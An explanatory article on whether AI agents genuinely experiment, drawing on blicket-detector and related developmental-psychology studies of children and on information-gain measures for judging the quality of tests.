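# Testing whether AI agents genuinely experiment, using tasks from developmental psychology

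## What counts as an experiment, and why test machines with children's tasks?

Developmental psychologists study how young children learn what causes what, often by handing a child an unfamiliar toy and recording what the child does with it. Since about 2020, AI researchers have given versions of the same tasks to AI agents, which are systems that choose an action, see its result and choose again. The researchers want to know whether an agent experiments, meaning that it acts in order to find something out, or reaches its answers some other way. This matters in practice because, as GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, people increasingly rely on language models for decisions that require the models to gather their own information first.

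Many of these tasks are based on one toy. A box sits on a table beside three objects, A, B and C, which differ in colour and shape. Some of the objects can make the box light up and play music, but a child can't tell which by looking. She may put any of them on the box, alone or together. Suppose she puts A on and the box stays dark. She then adds B and the box lights up. When she removes A, leaving only B, the box goes dark again.

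Objects that can set off the box are called "blickets", a word psychologists made up, and the box is called a blicket detector. Gopnik and Sobel built it for *Detecting blickets* (2000) to test whether two-, three- and four-year-olds would sort objects by a hidden causal power. In several later versions, an experimenter controlled the lights with a concealed switch, so the box could follow whatever rule the study needed.

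Most studies use two rules. Under a disjunctive (OR) rule, any single blicket turns the machine on. Under a conjunctive (AND) rule, the machine turns on only when all the blickets are on it together. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) gives everyday examples of both. An intruder or the wind can trigger a burglar alarm, whereas a microwave oven needs both a connected plug and a pressed button. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a three-object version in which A and B are blickets and C is not. Every possible test then comes out as follows.

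| Objects on the machine | Disjunctive (OR) rule | Conjunctive (AND) rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | lights | dark |
| B | lights | dark |
| C | dark | dark |
| A and B | lights | lights |
| A and C | lights | dark |
| B and C | lights | dark |
| A, B and C | lights | lights |

A learner who puts all three objects on the box will light it, but the result won't show which of the two rules applies. The child in the scene learned more. Her three tests rule out the OR rule, because if any single blicket were enough, two objects that each fail alone could not succeed together. Under the AND rule, the tests also show that A and B are both blickets and that C, which was off the box when it lit, is not. She could learn this only because she kept testing A after it first failed. If she had assumed that one blicket is always enough, she would have discarded A at once. Psychologists call this kind of belief,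 about what type of rule applies, an overhypothesis.

### Watching and intervening

The child's evidence is more informative because she chose what went on the box. If she had only watched someone else use it, always with A and B on it together, she would have seen the light come on every time but couldn't have told whether A, B or the combination caused it.

In a common philosophical example, a barometer's reading falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both. The reading is reliably correlated with storms, but pushing the needle down would not bring one on. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, builds an account of causation on this difference. Roughly, X causes Y if there is a way of intervening on X that would change Y. An intervention on X must affect Y only through the change in X, if it affects Y at all.

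Many deliberate actions fail that condition. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes an experimenter who freely chooses to give patients an ineffective drug. The patients recover because taking a drug has a placebo effect, not because of the drug itself. Similarly, if someone looks up the atmospheric pressure and sets a barometer needle by hand to match, the needle will predict storms as well as before without causing them. An intervention, in the plain sense of an action that sets one or more conditions in order to see what follows, makes an experiment possible, but it can still be a bad intervention.

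It also matters who performs the action. Kushnir and Gopnik (2005), in *Young Children Infer Causal Strength From Probabilities and Interventions*, note that people who act on a cause themselves can usually assume that they produced what follows. They have less reason to assume this when they watch somebody else act, and less still when they merely see two events occur together. Woodward allows that people still learn a great deal about causes from passive observation and from being told. Choosing a test and learning from its result are therefore separate abilities, which a study can test separately. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) does so by letting one participant choose the tests on a blicket detector and showing a second participant, the yoked control, the same tests and outcomes.

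### The child as scientist

Gopnik (2012) argues in *Scientific Thinking in Young Children* that young children learn from statistical patterns, informal experiments and other people, much as scientists do. The research she reviews overturned the view of Jean Piaget, the founder of developmental psychology, that preschool children are illogical and incapable of causal reasoning. She grants that children's play is less structured than a laboratory experiment, but adds that adults also have trouble designing a well-controlled one.

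Laura Schulz, a developmental psychologist at MIT, is among the critics of the idea of the child as scientist, though her own research grew out of it. In a 2015 lecture she called it a "really problematic metaphor". Science belongs to particular times and cultures, and the tiny minority of people who practice it find it hard, so it is an odd model for something every child does. Schulz still keeps the metaphor because science is distinctive in getting the world right. Anyone who wants to understand how new knowledge is possible has reason to look at the habits scientists share across fields, such as telling real causes from accidental associations, and to ask whether children have them in some form.

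According to *Baby in the Labcoat*, a paper by a group of philosophers, Gopnik and her colleagues make the stronger claim that the psychological processes behind children's learning are identical to those behind theory change in science. The paper calls this claim the Continuity Thesis and argues that it is false.

Testing machines doesn't require the Continuity Thesis, only a difference in behaviour between experimenting and fiddling about. *Where science starts* (Cook, Goodman and Schulz, 2011) proposes selectivity as that difference. A child who experiments will isolate a possible cause more often when there is something to learn from doing so than when there isn't, rather than simply doing more of everything. Cook and her co-authors do not claim that four-year-olds understand experimental design, and they expect children's experiments to be noisy, repetitive and easily disrupted by a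 harder task. This standard is modest, and researchers can apply it to anything that acts.

### What children's tasks offer for testing machines

Two kinds of agent appear in this literature. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In the three-object environment of Kosoy and colleagues, it sees an image of the detector and picks one of seven actions: putting on or taking off any of the three objects, or pressing a button to check whether the machine works. To get such agents to explore at all, programmers commonly add a bonus to the reward when they reach new or surprising situations, but this bonus doesn't give them a reason to test a particular hypothesis. In a language model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. GX-Chen and colleagues turned the detector into a text game for such agents. The model writes a command to put an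 object on the machine or take it off, and the game reports whether the light is on. The software around the model (its scaffold) adds each exchange to a running history that the model reads before its next move. When the model stops exploring or runs out of moves, it has to say whether each object is a blicket.

The case for borrowing from child psychology goes back at least to *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes it at more length in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. Infants and animals can't explain themselves, and adults readily attribute human thoughts to them. So researchers who study them have had to become good at coming up with more mundane explanations for impressive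 behaviour and testing them.

Developmental psychologists can use unfamiliar things to stop children from relying on prior knowledge. No child arrives at the laboratory knowing what a blicket is, for example. This doesn't work for language models, because the blicket literature is in their training text. When Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, first tried classic experiments on LaMDA, a Google language model, it cited published papers in its replies. They changed names, objects and colours throughout, and blickets became "zerpdas". A new word helps, but the structure of the puzzle stays the same and may also be in the training text.

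Control conditions address a different concern, that a learner may be responding only to association. Gopnik and Sobel included a task in which an object coincided with the machine lighting up but did not cause it. Children rarely used that association to decide what was a blicket. Mitchell's example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. These two controls showed that Hans was reading the questioner's expressions rather than doing arithmetic.

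Child psychologists also score what a learner does. Gopnik argues that Piaget underestimated preschoolers because he asked them open-ended questions about hypothetical situations. In her own studies, children had to make the machine go or make it stop. Lucas and colleagues asked only for yes-or-no judgments in their first experiment, since young children often struggle to put a causal hypothesis into words. Language models produce words easily, so the danger is overestimating them. Kosoy and colleagues observe that nobody could judge a child's abilities accurately from conversation alone, though people often judge language models that way. A blicket task records which objects the agent tried, in what order and when it stopped, as well as whether its answer was right. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) gives an agent up to 75 steps with five objects, after which the agent must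 name both the blickets and the rule.

Behaviour can mislead as well. An infant who does not reach for a hidden toy may know where it is but be unable to coordinate the search, and an agent may likewise fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A task can also be unsound despite a long history in psychology. Mitchell recounts a well-known 2007 finding that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. A second group later noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that infants' choices followed the bounce. The original study's first author disputed this, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. The task was less dependable than it had looked. The seventeen-year argument about it seems worth copying, but researchers have to start again with machines,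 since Mitchell also warns that a test that works well on humans may rest on assumptions that don't hold for an AI system.

### Five marks of experimenting

Cook, Goodman and Schulz use a cookery magazine's search for the perfect brownie to illustrate what an experimenter needs. The testers suspected that the kind of fat mattered, so they kept the total amount of fat constant and varied the proportion of solid to liquid. To do that, they had to know that something was uncertain, have a theory about which ingredients were relevant, know how to separate one ingredient's effect from another's, and see what they could change. The five marks below extend this list to what happens after the test. They are a working summary, not a standard agreed on by psychologists.

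1. The choice of test tracks what the learner does not know. If A has already lit a reliable box by itself, another try with A will teach little, and C is the better choice.
2. The test isolates a cause. The learner changes one thing and keeps the rest as it was. This need not mean trying objects singly: under an AND rule, the telling move is to take one object away from a pair that works.
3. The conclusion depends on the results obtained. Had A and B together left the box dark, the child in the opening scene should have given a different answer. A learner that would say the same thing whatever the box did has learned nothing from it, even if it happens to be right.
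4. Contrary results change the learner's mind. Here the evidence has to overcome something that the learner already believed. Someone convinced that one blicket is always enough, who then sees two apparent duds light the box together, should give up the conviction and not go looking for a way to save it.
5. The learner uses later what it has learned. It can turn the machine off on request, or bring what it knows about the rule to a new set of objects, as in the second half of the procedure that Lucas and colleagues used.

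All five marks come in degrees, and a learner can show some without the others. An agent that moves objects at random may eventually see every combination, and so collect all the evidence it needs, without showing the first mark. Another might choose its tests well but misread the results. A single score for right answers doesn't distinguish these cases, which is why GX-Chen and colleagues let language models explore for themselves and also gave them records of other explorers' tests and asked what followed.

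## What is the evidence that children experiment?

In the first blicket studies, the children did not choose any tests. In *Detecting blickets*, they watched an experimenter put objects on the machine. In one task, they saw which objects set it off and then said which were blickets. In another, they heard which objects were blickets and predicted which would set it off. Colour and shape could point to the wrong answer, and even the two-year-olds sometimes went by what an object did instead of how it looked. Some children also misremembered similar-looking objects as having had the same effect on the machine.

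Young children can therefore learn about a hidden causal power from a few demonstrations. It is harder to show that they look for such evidence themselves, because a child left alone with a toy will do many things just for fun. Studies that test for this compare children who have something to find out about a toy with children who have the same toy but little left to learn about it.

### Going back to an unexplained toy

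Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, showed 64 preschoolers, with an average age of four years and nine months, a red box with two levers. One lever made a toy duck pop up through the top, and the other raised a puppet made of drinking straws. Both came up in the middle of the box, so the children couldn't tell by looking which lever moved which. With 16 of the children, the experimenter and the child each pressed one lever at the same moment, three times. This evidence was confounded, meaning that two possible causes always occurred together and their effects couldn't be separated. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box with a single lever, told the child to play, and walked out of sight for 60 seconds.

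The other 48 children saw each lever work separately at least once, so they could tell what each one did. They were in three groups of 16, to rule out other reasons why a child might lose interest in the red box. One group saw the duck and the puppet exactly as often as the children with confounded evidence did. That took an extra round of counting and pressing, which might have bored them, so a second group had the same number of rounds as those children instead. Children in both groups had also pressed a lever alone and might have felt finished with it, so in the third group only the experimenter pressed a lever alone.

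Children usually prefer a new toy. Two of the comparison groups spent significantly longer with the new yellow box, and the group that never had a turn alone divided its time about evenly between the two boxes. The children with confounded evidence spent longer with the old red box. Twelve of those 16 children also used each lever separately at some point, which was enough to show how the box worked.

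That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because between 31% and 50% of children in the comparison groups also worked each lever separately, although they had already seen what each lever did and had spent less time with the red box. Cook and colleagues, including Schulz, later identified a more basic problem. A child who does more things to a puzzling toy will probably stumble on an informative action, even if she has no idea what makes it informative. The 2007 study shows that preschoolers notice where there is something to learn, but not whether they know how to learn it. The researchers also didn't ask the children afterwards what each lever did.

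Conflicting evidence, novelty and learning progress can also draw children back to a toy or game. *How is children's exploratory play influenced by evidence conflicting with their theory?* (van Schijndel and Raijmakers, 2010) describes an earlier experiment by Bonawitz, Lim and Schulz, in which six- and seven-year-olds were more likely to play with a balance toy after seeing it behave in a way that contradicted their own theory of balancing. *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) reports a study of 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game, in which they guessed where characters were hiding and could switch characters whenever they liked. Their choices depended on how new a character was and how much progress they were making.

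### Pulling the beads apart

Cook and colleagues designed their study so that playing more would not be enough to show that a child was experimenting. They used plastic beads that snap together and a machine that lit up and played music. Sixty preschoolers, four and a half years old on average, first watched an experimenter try four beads on the machine one at a time. All four beads activated the machine for a third of the children, and only two did for the rest.

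The experimenter then produced two new pairs of joined beads, one that the child could pull apart and one that was glued. Each pair made the machine go when laid flat on it. A child who had seen every earlier bead work could reasonably assume that these all worked too. A child who had seen only half of the earlier beads work could not know whether one or both beads in each new pair worked. The child could not test the glued beads individually, so the informative thing to do was to separate the loose pair and put each bead on the machine by itself.

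Only 1 of the 20 children who had seen every bead work separated the pair and tried both beads during the 60 seconds of play. Of the 40 who had seen half the beads work, 19 did. Children who separated the pair but tested only one bead were not counted. The researchers also sorted each child's play into seven kinds of activity. The groups engaged in about the same number, close to four, but differed in the one activity that the informative test required, playing with the separated beads on the machine.

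The children had already seen the experimenter test beads one at a time, so they could have been copying her. A second experiment, with 40 preschoolers, ruled this out by using only the glued pair. Some children in the pilot work had given the researchers the idea by standing the glued pair on end, so that only one bead touched the machine, and then turning it over to try the other. Nobody had shown them how to do this. In the experiment itself, 9 of the 20 children who had seen half the beads work tested each end this way, compared with 1 of the 20 who had seen all the beads work.

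The children believed that a bead has to touch the machine to affect it. In fact, anything that pressed on the machine's pressure-sensitive top would set it off while a hidden switch was on. Given what the children believed, though, their test was a good one. This is the best evidence in the preschool literature that young children design experiments as well as choose them. But it comes from small groups, and across both experiments 32 of the 60 children with a reason to isolate a bead did not do so within the minute. The study also doesn't show whether the successful children already understood the value of testing things separately or worked it out on the spot, by remembering that they had known what each bead did when the beads went on one at a time.

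### Four-year-olds and the AND rule

The experiments by Lucas and colleagues study how children draw conclusions, and the adult again chose what went on the machine. Later work with AI systems borrows heavily from their procedure, which has a training phase and a test phase. In training, the experimenter puts three objects on the machine, singly and then in pairs. A and C are blickets and B is not, but how the machine responds depends on which rule the child has been assigned.

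| Objects on the machine | OR training | AND training |
|---|---|---|
| A | lights | dark |
| B | dark | dark |
| C | lights | dark |
| A and B | lights | dark |
| A and C | lights | lights |
| B and C | lights | dark |

The test uses three new objects, D, E and F, and everyone sees the same results. In the version from the second experiment, they are:

1. D alone, three times. The machine stays dark.
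2. E alone, once. It stays dark.
3. D and F together. It lights.
4. D, E and F together. It lights.
5. D and F together again. It lights.

These results fit either rule. If one blicket is enough to activate the machine, D's three failures show that it is not a blicket, and F must have activated the machine by itself. If the machine needs two blickets, D's failures don't show whether it is a blicket, because no object could have activated the machine alone. D and F must then both be blickets, and E may or may not be one. So whether the learner calls D a blicket shows which rule the learner has carried over from training.

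After AND training, 92% of the children, mostly four- and five-year-olds, called D a blicket, compared with only 25% of the adults, who were Berkeley undergraduates. After OR training, the two groups gave similar answers, and most people in both said D was not a blicket.

The researchers had already found the same pattern in a first experiment with 32 children, and they designed much of the second to test other explanations for it. A tendency to say yes would not explain why children called D a blicket more often than E (68%), or more often than a "forgotten" object that never went on the machine. Children might also have been going by how often each object had been present when the light came on, which would have favoured D over E in the first version of the test. The researchers therefore added the step with all three objects. D and E were then each on the machine for as many successes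 as failures, and the children still favoured D.

Adults might also have understood the rule but been stricter about what they called a "blicket". To check, the experimenter asked everyone which objects they would use to turn the machine on. After AND training, 21 of 25 children chose more than one object, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. After OR training, no child chose more than one. A third experiment replaced the machine with flowers that might make a toy bear sneeze, in case adults had special expectations about electrical devices. None of the 27 adults judged the flower corresponding to D to be the kind that causes sneezing.

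Lucas and colleagues explain the difference by what each group expected beforehand. In their model, the probability that the machine lights with *n* blickets on it is

P(lights | *n*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*(*n* − *b*)))

where *b* sets roughly how many blickets the machine needs and *g* sets how reliable it is. A learner starts with some expectation about *b* and updates it by Bayes' rule as results come in. The adults' answers fitted an expected *b* of 0.2 with a variance of 0.05, which is close to certainty that one blicket is enough. The children's answers fitted an expected *b* of 1.2 with a variance of 1.9, a spread that includes machines needing one blicket, two or more. A few dark trials are enough to move the children's estimate, but barely shift the adults'.

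The same results would follow if children had ordinary expectations but were readier to jump to a new hypothesis, and the researchers say their data can't distinguish between the two accounts. They are also cautious about calling the children better learners. Most machines people meet probably do follow something like an OR rule, so an adult who assumes this will usually find the right answer, and find it sooner than a child would.

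Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, added 266 older children and adolescents, spread over the three training conditions, to the 2014 data on preschoolers and adults. The new groups' answers fall between those of the original two. After AND training, the share who called D a blicket was 92% at age four, 56% at six to seven, 60% at nine to eleven, 28% at twelve to fourteen and 25% among adults. Because the paper reuses the 2014 data for preschoolers and adults, it does not independently replicate the contrast between them.

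The decline is not a general loss of flexibility either. In a companion experiment, participants explained why dolls did or didn't play on toys that looked risky. Adults tended to attribute this to the doll's character even when the evidence pointed to the situation. Twelve- to fourteen-year-olds were more willing to follow the evidence than adults or six-year-olds were.

### Older children who can't run a fair test

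Children appear much less capable in research done in schools. *All Other Things Being Equal* (Chen and Klahr, 1999) examines the control of variables strategy, which means comparing two set-ups that differ in only one respect. In one task, a child had to find out, for example, whether the length of a spring affects how far it stretches. She had eight springs, each long or short, wide or narrow, and made of thick or thin wire. She chose two, hung them on a frame, and picked a heavy or light weight for each. Parallel tasks used balls rolling down ramps and objects sinking in water, also with four variables.

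The study divided 87 children aged seven to ten into three groups. One group received an explanation, with examples, of why a comparison should vary only one thing. They also answered questions about why they had designed each test the way they did and whether they could "tell for sure" from the result. A second group answered the questions without the explanation, and the third had neither. The children who received the explanation learned to set up fair comparisons and applied the method to the other tasks. The questions alone made no difference. Children who had learned the method also learned more about springs and ramps, because their tests were now informative.

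Practice alone seems to help little. Chen and Klahr cite a 1995 study by Deanna Kuhn and colleagues in which fourth graders, aged about nine or ten, investigated problems of this kind over 20 sessions. Even then, fewer than a quarter of the inferences they drew were valid. Adults did better, but fewer than three-quarters of their inferences were valid. One reason may be that a bad experiment doesn't look bad to the person running it, since one spring stretches further than the other whether or not the comparison was fair.

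Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, compared teaching with discovery in 112 third and fourth graders. Many more children learned to design an unconfounded experiment when they were taught how than when they explored the materials on their own. When the children later judged science-fair posters, those who had learned the method from instruction did as well as the few who had discovered it themselves.

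Untaught play also changes over these years. Colantonio, Bass and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play*, pooled five experiments with 432 children aged three to eleven. They coded each action as staying with the same kind of target, switching to a new one or stopping play, then estimated how likely each child was to make each move. Older children repeated themselves less, switched more and stopped sooner. The pattern varied across tasks and was most consistent when the toys were novel.

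Those results seem to show that older children explore more broadly, but results from another task suggest the opposite. In *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (Harhen, 2026), children, adolescents and adults searched for rewards in one patch after another. The younger participants left each patch sooner than the adults, and so saw more of the environment in the time available. A claim that an agent explores "like a child" therefore needs to specify both an age and a task. Neither measure shows whether a child is experimenting. A child can switch constantly between toys without learning how any of them works, and a child who repeats an action may be checking a surprising result.

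### How both findings can hold

Children probably don't lose the ability to isolate a cause between the ages of four and nine. The results differ because the studies used different tasks and different standards for success.

The spring task involves many more choices than the bead task. If there is one spring for each combination of length, width and wire, a child can choose among 28 pairs, and only 4 of them differ in length alone. She must also remember to hang equal weights. The bead task had two pairs of beads, one of which could be pulled apart. Its machine was also new to the children, whereas nine-year-olds already have ideas about springs and ramps that can interfere with their reasoning. Cook and colleagues give both reasons for the poor results in schools.

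Part of the difficulty may be settling on a question. *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?* reports on low-achieving sixth graders investigating a problem with several factors. Suggesting that they concentrate on finding out about one factor significantly affected how they handled the others, although nobody had told them to hold those constant. In the bead task, the experimenter gave children the question at the start, when she set the beads down and said she wondered what made the machine go.

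The scoring differs as well. Cook and colleagues looked only for selectivity, so one success in a minute of messy play counted. The school studies require repeated fair comparisons, and some also require a justification. Most of the preschoolers would have failed by that standard. They tend to do informative things in small, concrete situations, which doesn't require an explicit idea of what makes a test fair. School-age children usually have to be taught that idea. This is the most plausible reading, but it hasn't been demonstrated, because none of these studies gave both kinds of task to the same children.

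### Which marks of experimenting the studies measure

The studies address the five marks of experimenting as follows. "Partly" means that a study is relevant to a mark but does not isolate it.

| Study | Test tracks what the learner doesn't know | Test isolates a cause | Conclusion depends on results | Contrary results change the learner's mind | Learner uses the result later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
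| *Detecting blickets* | no | no | yes | no | partly |
| Schulz and Bonawitz | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Cook and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Lucas and colleagues; Gopnik and colleagues | no | no | yes | partly | yes |
| Chen and Klahr | no | yes | yes | partly | yes |

The AND-rule studies are rated only "partly" for changes of mind because the children were open-minded to begin with. Adults firmly expected an OR rule and mostly kept that belief. If four-year-olds hardly expected an OR rule, their success shows that they follow evidence, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would give up a firm belief.

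The preschool studies also examined choosing a test and learning from it separately. The children who separated the beads never had to say which ones worked, and the children who inferred the AND rule never picked a test. Schulz and Bonawitz cite research in which preschoolers used evidence they had produced in play to work out how the parts of a gear toy were connected, but Cook and colleagues note that those children had come upon the evidence by chance. Kosoy and colleagues combined choosing and learning in a blicket detector study by letting four- and five-year-olds explore an online version freely and then asking them which objects were blickets.

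## How can the quality of an experiment be measured?

When learners choose their own tests, as the children did in the online study by Kosoy and colleagues, researchers need a way to tell good choices from poor ones. The usual measure, which comes from statistics, is how much the experimenter can expect a test to reduce uncertainty about the right explanation. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, credit this measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

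### Uncertainty in bits

Suppose a learner is choosing among several explanations and gives each one, *h*, a probability P(*h*). Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the learner is:

H = −Σ P(*h*) log₂ P(*h*)

The sum is over all the explanations, and entropy is measured in bits. A learner who is certain has an entropy of 0. Someone waiting for the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. With *N* equally likely explanations, the entropy is log₂ *N*.

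Information gain is the entropy before a test minus the entropy after seeing its result. The learner doesn't know the result when choosing the test, so it has to weight each possible result by its probability. The average is the expected information gain (EIG):

EIG(test) = Σ P(result) × (H before the test − H after that result)

According to *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2018), computing such a score requires a set of hypotheses, a set of possible tests, a prediction of what each test would show, and a measure of how valuable each result would be.

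Information gain is easy to calculate for blicket detectors because each rule predicts either light or dark for every combination of objects. A result eliminates all the rules that predicted the opposite. If the rules are equally likely initially, the information gained is log₂(rules left before the test / rules left after it), which is the formula in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. The expected gain depends only on how evenly the remaining rules split between light and dark. An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum for a test with two possible results.

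### Three objects, eleven rules

If at least one of three objects, A, B and C, is a blicket, there are 11 distinguishable rules. Three of these have only one blicket, because the OR rule and the AND rule are then the same. The other eight come from the four sets of two or three blickets (AB, AC, BC and ABC), each of which can follow either an OR rule or an AND rule. If all 11 rules are equally likely, the learner starts with log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, of uncertainty.

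Four of the 11 rules predict that A alone will light the machine: "only A", "A or B", "A or C" and "A or B or C". The other seven predict that it will stay dark. The expected gain from testing A is therefore

(4/11) × log₂(11/4) + (7/11) × log₂(11/7) ≈ 0.95 bits

Testing A and B together gives the same amount of information, because seven rules predict light and four predict dark. Testing all three objects at once gives 0 bits, because every rule predicts that the machine will light. A learner who only wants to see the light come on should choose that test, since it is the only one certain to work.

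The table follows two learners until one rule is left. The first learner's tests are those of the child in the opening scene.

| True rule | Test | Result | Rules left (from 11) | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | A | dark | 7 | 0.65 |
| A AND B | A and B | lights | 3 | 1.22 |
| A AND B | B | dark | 1 | 1.58 |
| A OR B | A | lights | 4 | 1.46 |
| A OR B | B | lights | 2 | 1.00 |
| A OR B | C | dark | 1 | 1.00 |

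Both learners gained the same total, because both went from 11 rules to one. Both began by testing A, which was an equally good choice for each, but one gained more than twice as much from it because the machine responded differently. Expected gain is therefore the fairer measure of how well someone chose a test, while actual gain measures how much evidence they collected. Both learners were slightly lucky to finish in three tests. Three yes-or-no results can distinguish at most eight possibilities, so no method can guarantee finding one rule out of 11 that quickly.

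Published studies usually count more hypotheses than this. For *N* objects, both GX-Chen and colleagues and *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* count 2^(*N*+1), because each object either is or isn't a blicket and the rule is either OR or AND. With three objects, two of the 16 hypotheses contain no blickets, and each single-blicket hypothesis appears twice, once as OR and once as AND. With four objects, there are 32 hypotheses, of which 26 are distinguishable and contain at least one blicket. The double counting hardly changes the value of a first test. It matters more when there is only one blicket, because no test can then separate the last two hypotheses. Both studies avoid this in their main experiments by using two blickets.

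### A near-optimal explorer

Researchers can also use expected gain to judge a whole sequence of tests. For their text game, GX-Chen and colleagues wrote a program called the InfoGain Oracle, which keeps a list of all the hypotheses that fit the results so far and treats them as equally likely. It computes the expected gain of the combination that each possible move would produce, then makes the move with the highest expected gain. A second program, which moves objects at random, provides a lower bound. Researchers can then compare a language model agent's record with those of both programs.

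### Are AND rules harder to find?

Researchers disagree about whether AND rules are inherently harder than OR rules. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that they are not, because the oracle found the right answer every time under either rule. With eight objects, two of them blickets, it needed an average of 12.7 moves under AND and 14.6 under OR.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, which has several of the same authors, explains the difficulty differently. Adults ran an average of 9.6 tests when the rule was AND and 6.4 when it was OR. The paper attributes the difference to the greater ambiguity of results under an AND rule. Under an OR rule, one success with A alone shows that A is a blicket. A success with A and B together could be due to A, B or the combination.

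That is true of successes, but failures are informative too. In the three-object example, a pair that lights the machine leaves seven possible rules, while a pair that fails leaves four, the same number as a single object that lights it. Suppose the truth is A AND B, and the learner tests B with C (dark), then A with C (dark), then A with B (lights). The number of rules left falls from 11 to 4, then 2, then 1, just as it did for the learner who tested A, B and C one at a time under A OR B.

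OR and AND rules take the same number of tests to identify because they are mirror images of each other. Putting one blicket on an empty machine turns it on under an OR rule, and taking one blicket off a full machine turns it off under an AND rule. Swapping "on the machine" with "off the machine", and "light" with "dark", turns every OR rule into the AND rule for the same blickets. The same swap turns any sequence of tests that identifies an OR rule into an equally long sequence that identifies the matching AND rule. This holds for any number of objects, as long as the learner can test any combination and considers each OR rule as likely as its AND counterpart.

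The difference comes from which tests people run first. A learner who tests A, B and C singly has the answer after three tests if the truth is A OR B. If the truth is A AND B, all three tests fail, leaving four possible AND rules and one to three more tests to run. Under AND rules, the adults did tend to start with single objects and gradually move on to pairs. A learner who started with all the objects on the machine and removed one at a time would instead take longer to identify OR rules.

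Starting with single objects can be sensible. Suppose a learner is 90% sure that one blicket is enough to light the machine. If she divides that 90% equally among the seven rules under which a single object can light it, and the remaining 10% equally among the four AND rules, testing a single object gives her an expected 1.00 bit of information and testing a pair only 0.73. She should therefore begin with single objects, although she will probably need more tests if the rule turns out to be AND. Single objects also take the fewest moves to test in a game that begins with most objects on the floor, as GX-Chen's does.

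So AND rules take longer for a learner who expects OR rules, as the adults in the study by Lucas and colleagues did, but AND rules are not inherently harder.

### Simpler measures

Some measures don't require a list of hypotheses. Researchers who work on reinforcement learning often count how many distinct situations an agent has visited, which here means distinct combinations of objects. Suppose A lights the machine, and the learner then tries A with B, A with C, and all three together. The count reaches four, but the last three tests add no information because the four rules still in play all predict light each time. The four tests yield 1.46 bits in total, whereas testing A, B and C singly would yield about 3.5 bits in three tests if the rule is A OR B.

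GX-Chen and colleagues compared the two measures across language models, prompts and rules in the eight-object game. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that agents with higher scores were always more accurate. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with information gain, but only 0.33 with the number of distinct combinations.

The number of moves before stopping correlated with accuracy at −0.35. The researchers take this as a hint that the models have a good sense of when they have explored enough. But the same correlation would arise if weak explorers took longer and still answered incorrectly. The number of moves is hard to interpret without knowing what remained uncertain when the model stopped. For example, a model that stops after three tests has done enough if only one rule is still possible, but has stopped too early if four are.

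Researchers can also count controlled comparisons, the fair tests that Chen and Klahr taught. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tracked 40 measures of how language model agents look for the causes of an outcome in noisy data. Only the number of controlled experiments clearly separated strong models from weak ones. Final answers were less informative, because the two weakest models named exactly the right set of causes in 13% and 33% of cases despite settling only 2% and 5% of the candidates.

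A controlled comparison can still be pointless. In the three-object example, once A has lit the machine, adding B changes only one thing but teaches the learner nothing. In GX-Chen's game, every move changes exactly one object, so even the random program makes only controlled comparisons.

Another measure is whether learners try to prove themselves wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to find out what it was. The rule was that the numbers increase. He then compared how many triples contradicted each person's current guess with how many fitted it. The ratio was 1.79 among people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 among the rest.

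As Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, a test that fits the current guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. Someone who thinks the rule is A OR B and tests A alone expects the light to come on. If the rule is really A AND B, the light stays off, which refutes the guess. Wason's ratio would still count this good test as a confirming one.

### Empowerment

Learners may also want control over a thing, as well as knowledge of it. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the term "empowerment" for how much an agent's actions determine what happens. For a given way of choosing actions, the calculation is

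H(outcome) − H(outcome, given the action)

An agent's empowerment is high when many outcomes are possible and its action determines which one occurs. An agent can seek empowerment whether or not the outcomes bring a reward. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) compares a light switch with a dimmer dial. The dial gives more empowerment because it offers many levels of brightness. If each turn produced a random level, the dial would give less empowerment than the switch.

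They argue that empowerment and causal learning support each other, since knowing what causes what gives a learner more control, and trying to gain control reveals causes. As an example of the desire for control, they cite research from the 1970s in which a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to make the mobile move. They kept kicking even after they had stopped looking at it, except for a brief glance to check that it still worked.

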